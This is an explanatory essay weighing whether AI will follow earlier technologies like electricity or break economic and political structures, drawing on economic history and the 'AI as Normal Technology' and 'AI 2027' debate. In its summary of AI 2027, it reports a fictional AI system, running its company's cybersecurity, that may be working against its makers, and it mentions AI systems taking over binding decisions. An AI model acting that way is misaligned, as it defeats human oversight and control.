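# Will Societies Adapt to AI as They Did to Earlier Technologies, or Will It Break Economic and Political Structures?

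## What are the two scenarios?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a computer program. The first scenario is a smooth transition, in which AI's effects arrive slowly enough for existing economic and political institutions to adjust, even if some people suffer badly on the way. The second is a structural break, in which AI ends at least one of three patterns that have held for generations: rich economies grow at a fairly steady rate, workers receive more than half of national income, and rulers need the cooperation of the people they rule.

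### Where the debate comes from

Two texts published in April 2025 gave the argument its present form. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that AI, like electricity and the internet, is powerful, slow to take full effect, and open to human control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research and by the end of 2027 has systems that outdo the best humans at every mental task.

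The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*, and tried to make the story concrete enough to be proved wrong. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, while a detailed one offers specific hypotheses, some of them improbable. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. If 2027 passes without the predicted events, that would therefore be stronger evidence against the scenario's timing than against its account of how events would unfold.

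Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write such a story. They say in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, that when people ask them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They describe what they regard as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it. In the essay, they also recommend that people treat AI as a tool and keep control of it.

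The growth economist Charles Jones, quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, similarly distinguishes between a scenario in which AI "drastically accelerates economic growth" and one of "business as usual". He considers both possible.

The chatbots of 2023 answered one typed question at a time. The leading systems of late 2026 also work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the software breaks it into steps, searches the web, writes and runs programs, checks the results and tries again. Programming has changed most. The technology publisher O'Reilly, looking ahead to 2026, reported profound changes in how software developers work. It noted that coding suits AI unusually well because the problems are well defined, feedback is immediate and there are a huge number of examples to learn from. Researchers in other fields use the systems too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic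 Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, disclose that they used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, as a research and writing assistant. AI still usually worked under supervision in May, when Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that it could not yet perform any job from 2022 from end to end, not even translation or customer support. AI is changing quickly enough that this judgement may already need checking by autumn.

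### Speed, size, work and power

The disagreement over speed is more about how quickly AI will be used than how quickly it will be invented. Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. Homes first used electricity for lighting and later for refrigerators, which changed how families shop. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, including the changes in work, firms and law that this requires. In an afternoon, a clinic can buy software that writes up patients' visits, but it may take years for doctors to trust the notes, insurers to accept them and a court to decide who is liable for a mistake.

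Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies. Kokotajlo and colleagues emphasize recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress compounds. In their scenario, AI first matches the best human programmer, while working faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Nine months later, it is much better than the best human at every mental task. They acknowledge that the whole progression could be up to about five times slower or faster.

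Size means how much richer the economy becomes. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the car, the computer and the internet all arrived in that period, so a technology can transform daily life without changing the growth rate much. In a smooth transition AI would do the same, and output would keep doubling every 35 years or so. In a break, growth would speed up. Korinek and colleagues worked out three scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them. In the most extreme one, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, a rate at which output doubles in about five years.

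For most people, the role of human work matters more than either. AI can automate a task, as a ticket machine does when it sells tickets in place of a station clerk, or augment a worker, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. Whether AI mainly automates or augments affects the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work. If a café has $100 left after paying its suppliers and $60 of that goes to the staff, its labour share is 60 percent, about the same as that of the United States. The other $40, the capital share, goes to the owners of the business, the building and the machines.

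In the smooth scenario, people keep most of their bargaining position because there is always work left for them to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to be telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They borrow an example from Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers. Besides driving, truckers secure the load, watch its temperature, inspect and repair the vehicle, and handle paperwork and customers. Software that drives on the highway leaves most of these other tasks to the trucker. Each such task is a bottleneck, because AI does not speed it up and it therefore limits what the whole process can produce.

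Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) would remove the bottlenecks. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, defines it as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning new tasks and coordinating with others, but faster and more cheaply. An office worker might picture a remote colleague who learns any desk job as well as the best person in the firm and whom the firm can copy a thousand times overnight. When earlier machines took over a task, workers moved to another, but strong AGI would learn that next task too, and sooner than they could.

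*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates the two scenarios by whether human thinking remains essential. As long as it does, human thinking becomes the scarce ingredient as AI grows abundant, so AI's share of income rises at first and then shrinks back towards zero. Once human thinking is no longer essential, physical capital (factories, power plants, machines) becomes the scarce ingredient. The income share of human mental work (π<sub>H</sub>) then tends to 0, and the share of physical capital (π<sub>K</sub>) tends to 1. The economy approaches these limits over time, with no predicted date for reaching them.

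Economic models usually leave out power. A power structure is the lasting arrangement of who can make binding decisions and what those people depend on to keep their position. In an apartment building where residents elect a board and pay the fees that fund it, the board listens to them because it needs their votes and money. If an outside investor began paying all the bills, the rules might stay the same on paper, but the board would have much less reason to act on residents' complaints. Governments likewise depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge of AI. In a political break, binding decisions pass to a few people or to AI systems that no longer need everyone else. That could happen through a seizure of power or through gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as the economy, culture and the state depend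 less on people.

Some writers take a position between the scenarios. O'Reilly considers a mixture most likely, with something like AGI for coding, text and video while AI remains a normal technology for physical tasks and complex reasoning. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI's typical effects to be predictable and its worst risks to be unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such mixtures tend to be inconsistent, because the two camps hold different theories of how technology affects society. Outcomes can still fall between the scenarios, since one industry may change in three years while another takes thirty. The theories are harder to combine, because either better AI overcomes the obstacles to its own use or most of those obstacles lie outside the technology and remain.

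### What "normal" and "break" do not mean

Even a "normal" technology can change society a great deal. Thompson writes that new technologies have normally brought bubbles, monopolies that governments had to rein in, lost jobs, and a period of dangerous products before regulation caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could in the long run automate most mental tasks, much as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that "normal" is the wrong word for a change of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, and later wrote that in an ideal world their title would have been "AI as Technology". The objection has some force against the label, but it doesn't undermine their claims about pace and control.

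"Break" also does not mean catastrophe. The Industrial Revolution broke earlier limits on growth, and few people would now want those limits back. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five workers in mental occupations is unemployed by 2030 and the labour share falls to 45 percent. Yet wages in all other occupations, such as construction, are 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI, so an electrician could end up much better off. In *AI 2027*, humans remain in control in one of the two endings.

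### Economic and political breaks can come apart

Growth and power need not change together. Jones gives one reason why AI's harms could outrun its gains. AI must take over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back before it can speed up the whole economy, but it may do great damage by breaking just one link, for instance by hacking the financial system. Similarly, a ruler who wants to stop protests needs AI that recognises faces, not AI that can run a factory. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

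| | Power structure holds | Power structure breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary growth** | Staff supervise AI; elections still remove governments | AI surveillance lets a ruler ignore the public |
| **Explosive growth** | Output doubles every five years; voters decide how to share it | AI does most work; a few people or AI systems decide |

In the scenario of ordinary growth and stable politics, an insurance office in 2040 might use software to draft the decision on every claim, while its staff write the software's instructions, investigate unusual cases and talk to angry customers. Taxes on wages still fund much of what the state does, and governments that lose elections leave office. But the transition is hard for some towns, which have lost their main employer.

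Explosive growth with a working democracy is harder to picture, since no country has lived through it. Suppose AI and robots do most paid work and output doubles every five years. Parliament taxes the owners of the machines and pays every citizen an income, courts can still order an AI company to open its records, and the opposition wins an election by promising a higher payment. Korinek and colleagues note that in a much richer economy with less work, how people receive resources may have to change. But their model omits politics, so its growth figures are compatible with either column of the table.

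Ordinary growth with AI-aided autocracy has the most evidence behind it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of unrest across China since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. After local unrest, the authorities bought more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. None of this required strong AGI or an AI-driven boom. But China was already an autocracy, so the finding shows how AI can strengthen an existing regime and doesn't show that it can end a democracy. A full example would be a country that grows at its usual 2 percent while its government, once it can identify every organiser before a march begins, stops holding elections it might lose.

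*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which economic and political structures break at the same time. By June 2027, researchers at OpenBrain wake every morning to another week's worth of progress, made mostly by AI, and know that their own work will matter for only a few more months. The company keeps its strongest systems to itself. The President and a small circle of officials receive briefings, while the public learns from a leaked memo that the newest system, which by then also runs the company's cybersecurity, may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause, but a committee of company managers and government officials decides whether to continue.

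## How did societies absorb earlier technologies?

The hope of a smooth transition to AI rests largely on precedent. Steam, electricity and computers all changed how people worked, and the countries that adopted them first are now far richer than they were, and many more of their people can vote. But the adjustment often took longer than a working life, and some governments fell during it.

### Electricity in the factory

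Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how American factories ran before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried power down to the machines. The whole network ran all day, even when few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop an entire room. Because every machine had to connect to a shaft, managers lined the machines up along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

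Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, so in some textile mills one large motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for each cluster of machines. A department could then run or stop on its own, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up at most about 3 percent of the cost of a product, so this saving cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

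The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, but it let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told fellow engineers in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. These early enthusiasts may have overstated the typical gain, but their reports show that engineers understood the real advantage of electricity some twenty years before it appeared in national figures.

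| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and 72 percent in the next ten. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, use a broader measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

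Owners waited mainly because their old plants still worked. A mill built around steam and shafts could keep earning money for decades, so tearing it down for a better layout did not pay. Electricity also had to get cheaper, which it did after about 1914, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators and state regulators took over from town governments that had kept the networks small. Labour then became expensive as war and later legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Firms that were building new plants anyway had good reason to build them for unit drive and to keep reliable staff.

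The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on American circumstances, and other technologies need not repeat it. Computing fits the pattern quite well, though. David (1990), in "The Dynamo and the Computer", observed that Edison's first lamp and power station were as old in 1900 as Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor were when he wrote. In David's 1989 version of the argument, people in 1900 might have said that they saw dynamos everywhere "but in the economic statistics". Sceptics replied that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* answered them with further historical evidence. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, as David's comparison implied, but it slowed again after about a decade.

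### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory costs money long before it raises output, and the statistics capture the cost better than the result. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this pattern. A general-purpose technology needs investment in new processes, products, business models and skills. National accounts measure these intangible investments poorly, even when they create something valuable for the firm.

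Suppose 100 workers make 100 desks a day, and the firm moves ten of them to planning a new production line. Output falls to 90 desks with the same 100 workers on the payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the planners are producing something useful. Once the line opens, all 100 workers return to making desks and turn out 120 a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 desks to 120. The true gain is smaller, because part of the increase depended on the planners' earlier work, which wasn't counted as output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

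Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that counting the intangibles linked to computer hardware and software raised US total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Corrected productivity therefore grew only about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official measure over those thirteen years, so mismeasurement was too small to have hidden a boom. The working paper also found that the effect of AI-related investment was small but growing.

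The J-curve makes early productivity figures hard to interpret, because a technology that will raise productivity in twenty years and one that never will can both disappoint at first. Weak growth is a reason for patience only if firms are visibly reorganising, as American manufacturers were when they built single-storey plants in the 1920s.

### Engels' pause

American workers' wages rose sharply during the boom of the 1920s, but British workers in the early Industrial Revolution waited decades for large gains. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning what a wage could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent while the real wage rose only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage rose 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English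 working class appeared in 1845, about when the pause was ending.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, a year | Growth in the real wage, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

A child who started work at age ten in 1800 would have been 40 before the average wage began to rise. Workers often did worse than average if machines took over their trade. Skilled spinners and weavers lost their livelihoods, and some smashed the machines in the Luddite riots.

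Allen attributes the pause to the demand for capital. New inventions made machines and factories more profitable, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent, while labour's fell from about 60 percent to around half. In his model, property owners do the saving, so their higher profits paid for more machines and factories. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output, and by 1900 the labour share had returned to about 60 percent.

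Other economic historians blame the stagnation of wages on poor harvests and the wars against Napoleon, which made food expensive, and on the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept it expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces both the stagnation and the later rise without these events, so he suspects that they were incidental. If wages lagged because technology raised the demand for capital, the same could happen with AI or any other new technology that needs a great deal of equipment. The episode is a weaker guide to the effects of AI if war and tariffs held wages down.

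Gregory Clark denies that the pause happened. By his estimates, wages grew faster and the economy more slowly than in the figures Allen uses, which would make workers the winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing and relies on what he describes as the most widely used estimates. Because both rely on reconstructed data, the exact size of the gap between wages and output is less certain than two-digit percentages make it look.

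### New work for displaced workers

Wages recover only if displaced people find other work worth paying for, as they did when farming shrank. Quartz (2026) reports that farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. The descendants of farmhands went into factories, offices, hospitals and occupations that did not exist when the tractor arrived.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer a way to measure this. They picture production as a range of tasks, running from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income is

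labour share = N − I

If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers receive 60 percent. Automation that raises I to 0.5 cuts their share to 50 percent. If inventors and firms then create new tasks that people do better than machines, N rises to 1.1 and the share returns to 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first effect displacement and the second reinstatement. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, but automation alone always lowers workers' share.

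From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35 percent, an imbalance that cut the demand for labour by about 10 percent over the period. Productivity growth also slowed, and total pay per capita grew by 1.33 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent in the earlier period.

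Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe tasks being automated or invented, so they inferred both from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers. They removed the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, then counted a remaining fall as displacement and a remaining rise as reinstatement. The share could also fall because firms gained more power to hold down pay or raise prices. But the estimates are consistent with independent evidence. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs shifted further against labour, and those with more new job titles shifted towards it.

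Recovery after a wave of automation is therefore not guaranteed. It was strong in the nineteenth century. While machines were replacing farmhands, labour's share of income within American industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890. The recovery was much weaker in the thirty years before today's AI systems appeared.

### What happened to politics

Britain shows that political institutions can adapt a great deal but may do so slowly. Parliament outlawed trade unions in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824 and gave unions firm legal standing only in the 1870s. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to much of the middle class but left out nearly all factory workers. Parliament rejected mass petitions from the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for all men, in 1839, 1842 and 1848. Many urban working men gained the vote in 1867 and many rural ones in 1884. Universal male suffrage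 came in 1918, and women could vote on equal terms from 1928. State pensions and national insurance against sickness and unemployment began between 1908 and 1911, about 150 years after Allen's wage figures begin.

Germany built its welfare state earlier and under a less democratic government. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age pensions in 1889, while a law against socialist organisations was in force. Scholars still argue over how far fear of revolution drove such concessions.

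That fear had a basis, as revolutions broke out in 1848 in France, the German states, the Austrian Empire and much of Italy. Failed harvests and an industrial slump had left many people hungry or out of work, craftsmen faced competition from factory goods, and the middle classes wanted constitutions. The French king fled, and France gave all men the vote. Yet by the end of 1849 the old rulers had regained control almost everywhere else, and in 1851 France's elected president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, seized power in a coup. Britain, the most industrialised country, had no revolution. Industrialisation contributed to the unrest on the continent, but how industrialised a country was does not predict whether its government fell.

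The damage was far greater between the world wars. About six million Germans were registered as unemployed in early 1932. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and within six months the Nazis were the only legal party. In the United States about a quarter of workers were unemployed in 1933, but elections continued and Congress created Social Security, the national pension system, in 1935. Benito Mussolini had taken power in Italy in 1922, well before the Great Depression. Mass unemployment is thus neither necessary for fascism nor enough to produce it. A lost war, a weak constitution and elites willing to bring extremists into government also mattered in Germany.

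The unemployment of the 1930s came mostly from a financial collapse and governments' response to it, not from machines. Germany's experience is still relevant to AI because it shows what sudden job loss can do to a young democracy with few defenders, whatever the cause. If AI displaced workers gradually, the problem would be milder. A society with secure courts and generous unemployment insurance would also start from a stronger position than Germany did in 1930.

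### Precedents for a break

Sometimes a society's economic and political structure did not survive a new technology. Farming began in the Middle East more than 11,000 years ago, and hunter-gatherers slowly settled beside their fields. The first states appeared there some 6,000 years later. One common explanation is that grain ripens at a predictable time and keeps well in storage, so a ruler's officials could find it, measure it and take a share. Farming supported far larger populations and made possible kings, taxes and armies that could live off other people's harvests. No group of foragers could have kept its old way of making decisions just by adjusting a few rules.

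The next great change was in economic growth. For thousands of years before 1800, output per person hardly grew in the long run, because larger populations absorbed most of the extra output from better methods. By Allen's figures, British output per worker would have taken about 270 years to double at its 1760–1800 growth rate, but about 60 years at its 1830–1860 rate. Voters have since come to expect growth that would once have seemed extraordinary.

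Both events were structural breaks, but neither was sudden. Farming and the state took millennia, and British growth took more than half a century to reach its new rate. A slow pace gives institutions time to adjust, but it does not guarantee that the old ones will survive.

The effects of the Industrial Revolution also depended on where people lived. By the usual estimates, China and India together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and less than a tenth in 1900. India came under British rule during that period. Britain sent steam-powered gunboats up China's rivers in the war of 1839 to 1842, and after losing, China had to give up Hong Kong and open its ports. Chinese officials had to deal with a foreign power that had adapted to steam engines first, rather than with steam engines in Chinese factories. The transition could look like a century of gradual reform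 from London, but in Delhi and Guangzhou foreigners took over part or all of the government's power.

### Diffusion and national power

Some countries gain from such shifts while others fall behind. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology across its whole economy. The usual explanation is that it goes to the country that invents the key technology or dominates the fastest-growing new industry. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that no nation can easily keep all the inventions in electricity or computing to itself, and that the gains come when many different industries use them.

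Ding said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands through the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanisation to industry after industry. His account gives cotton mills less weight than most histories do. Japan is his contrasting example. In the 1980s many Americans expected it to overtake the United States through its lead in electronics. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding attributes Japan's failure to do so to the United States' broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, who could bring computers into ordinary businesses.

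Ding therefore emphasizes education and training. On this view, a country with a slightly worse AI model and a million people who know how to fit AI into hospitals, farms and tax offices would beat a country with the best model and few such people. This supports the expectation of a gradual transition, since training a workforce takes years. But the theory rests on a few industrial revolutions, all involving technologies that skilled people had to install. If AI systems could do that work themselves, a shortage of engineers would hold a country back much less, and a lead in invention might matter more than it did with steam or computers.

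### Which past is the right comparison?

Any new event resembles several groups of past events, and a forecast based on history changes with the group chosen. This is called the reference-class problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan draws on two comparisons. He uses the electrification of factories to show why firms must reorganise before they benefit from AI. He also predicts that people will mostly specify and supervise what AI does, and cites the Industrial Revolution as proof that work has changed almost completely before.

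Electrification and the Industrial Revolution support different conclusions about AI. Electrification took about forty years and brought large economic gains, and American democracy survived it. The Industrial Revolution included Engels' pause, the revolutions of 1848 and the conquest of India. Anyone who uses it as a model for how work will change has to consider it as a model for politics too. Electrification was itself a later stage of industrialisation, so a single technology can spread smoothly during a much larger upheaval.

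Makrehchi adds computing and nuclear weapons to the comparison, and argues that no past transition was a complete rupture, because new norms and institutions eventually made each one governable. His list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. That is wrong for the Aztec and Inca empires, since neither existed fifty years after the first Spanish soldiers reached it. Some institutions will govern after almost any upheaval short of extinction, but they may not be the ones people had before or would have chosen.

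The right comparison for AI should depend on how much it ends up doing. Electricity replaced one source of power with a better one, and people still ran the machines. If AI mostly speeds up particular tasks in offices and laboratories, it will resemble electricity. Strong AGI would take over thinking as engines took over lifting and hauling, so it would be comparable to industrialisation or farming. Those two cases are far too few to estimate a probability from.

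Whether a society seems to have adapted successfully also depends on when someone judges it. By Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain was 2.8 times as high in 1900 as in 1780, and the real wage was 2.5 times as high. A historian in 1900 could reasonably conclude that growth had enriched workers almost as much as the country. In 1820, however, wages had been flat for two decades, unions were illegal and few men could vote, so an observer then would not have called the transition a success. Both judgements are accurate, but most of the people who bore the early hardship had died by 1900.

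If a pause as long as Britain's began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, wages would lag until 2082, when a worker now aged 25 would be over 80. AI may well spread faster than steam did. If the whole process ran four times as fast, wages would lag for fifteen years instead of sixty, which a person could live through. But Parliament took more than a century to get from banning unions to insuring the unemployed, and at four times the speed, legislatures would have to make equivalent reforms in about thirty years.

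## Why might AI follow the same path?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to take decades because a lot of work has to happen between a discovery and its effects. A better AI model changes little until a company builds a product on it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work.

### Four stages and their speed limits

In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished the invention of AI methods from the products built on them and from the slow spread of those products. They have since settled on four stages. Narayanan illustrates each with a programming example and names the kind of evidence that would show progress.

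| Stage | Example from programming | Evidence of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Research fashions, hardware, cost |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | Unreliability, lack of practice on real cases |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys of use | Habits, time to learn, safety rules |
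| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisational change, law |

Progress in methods matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Research can stall when everyone pursues the same idea, and for decades the field neglected neural networks, the approach behind today's AI. But they say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the slow stages come afterwards. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and some of them warmed to the normal technology view, the two replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that these people might have misunderstood it, since neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against the view.

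Products have to be reliable, and AI's reliability has improved more slowly than its ability. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote Narayanan gave to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July, explains how two AI agents with the same score can differ in reliability. Suppose both score 70 percent. One handles 70 kinds of customer request perfectly and always fails on 30 others, so a firm can safely give it the 70. The other fails unpredictably three times in ten on every kind of request, so someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is a technical limit, though, and Narayanan hopes it will ease.

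Learning from real use takes time too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but they needed more than two decades because a mistake on a real street can kill someone. Mistakes in an office are less dangerous, but much of what the staff know isn't written down, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Because many firms won't share their data, each may also have to teach its AI separately.

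Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because simple formulas are easier to check. They contrast these with a tool from Epic, an American hospital software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases doctors had already diagnosed. Regulators also write rules to guard against such failures, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

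Reorganisation is the slowest stage, as it was when factories adopted electricity. Narayanan said in July that it had not really begun even in programming. It sometimes requires many institutions to act together, and they may fail to. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Law can slow a technology's adoption or speed it up. In 2000 an American law made electronic signatures valid, which encouraged online commerce, and the use of small drones grew rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. Speeding up one step may not speed up the whole process. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit file more documents, the lawyers get more done, but their clients may wait just as long for a judgment.

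### What an exam score leaves out

In 2023 OpenAI's model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates in the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this revealed very little about whether it could do a lawyer's job. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and language models are especially good at retrieving and applying memorised information. Testing AI on sorting clients' requests by area of law is also easy, because each request has a right answer. Court filings can't be graded against an answer key, because preparing them takes judgement and good lawyers may disagree about strategy. But automating filings would change the profession far more than automating sorting. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure what people take it to measure.

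The bar exam example is dated, because AI companies now also demonstrate systems that carry out long projects. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an entire operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or the records that outsiders would need to check whether the agents had copied existing work. But they accepted that the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. As AI completes longer pieces of work, the argument for the normal technology view has to depend less on the flaws in tests and more on what people must do before and after the AI's part.

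Programming is the best place to look for evidence that AI might follow the same path. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into three parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for its faults. AI mostly speeds up the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software.

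That is good evidence for bottlenecks. But 30 percent is not a small gain, and it came before firms had reorganised, so it can't show how large the gains will eventually be. The "won't" in the title also depends on two other claims. The first is that people will move to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones. Strong AGI would undermine this, since it would make the harder decisions at least as well as people do. The second is that societies will insist on having a person answer for the result, which is a political choice.

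### Does AI spread faster because it is software?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a tool long before they change how they work. A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, while factory owners who wanted electricity had to wait for wires and motors. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used AI that generates text or images, but this use took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. All these figures predate the agents of 2026.

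Narayanan and Kapoor concede one difference from the past. Many people first tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, years before they could afford a connection at home, so they had time to learn about it while prices were high. AI tools become available all at once. They think this has probably made adoption slightly faster and has made it feel dramatically faster.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that these averages miss the point because the boldest users set the pace, however slowly hospitals and courts move. It cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These people did not wait for their employers to buy and approve a special tool. But Narayanan and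 Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The figures for doctors are too far apart, for about the same time, to establish how fast AI is spreading, and even the higher one is weak evidence of whether hospitals have changed how they work.

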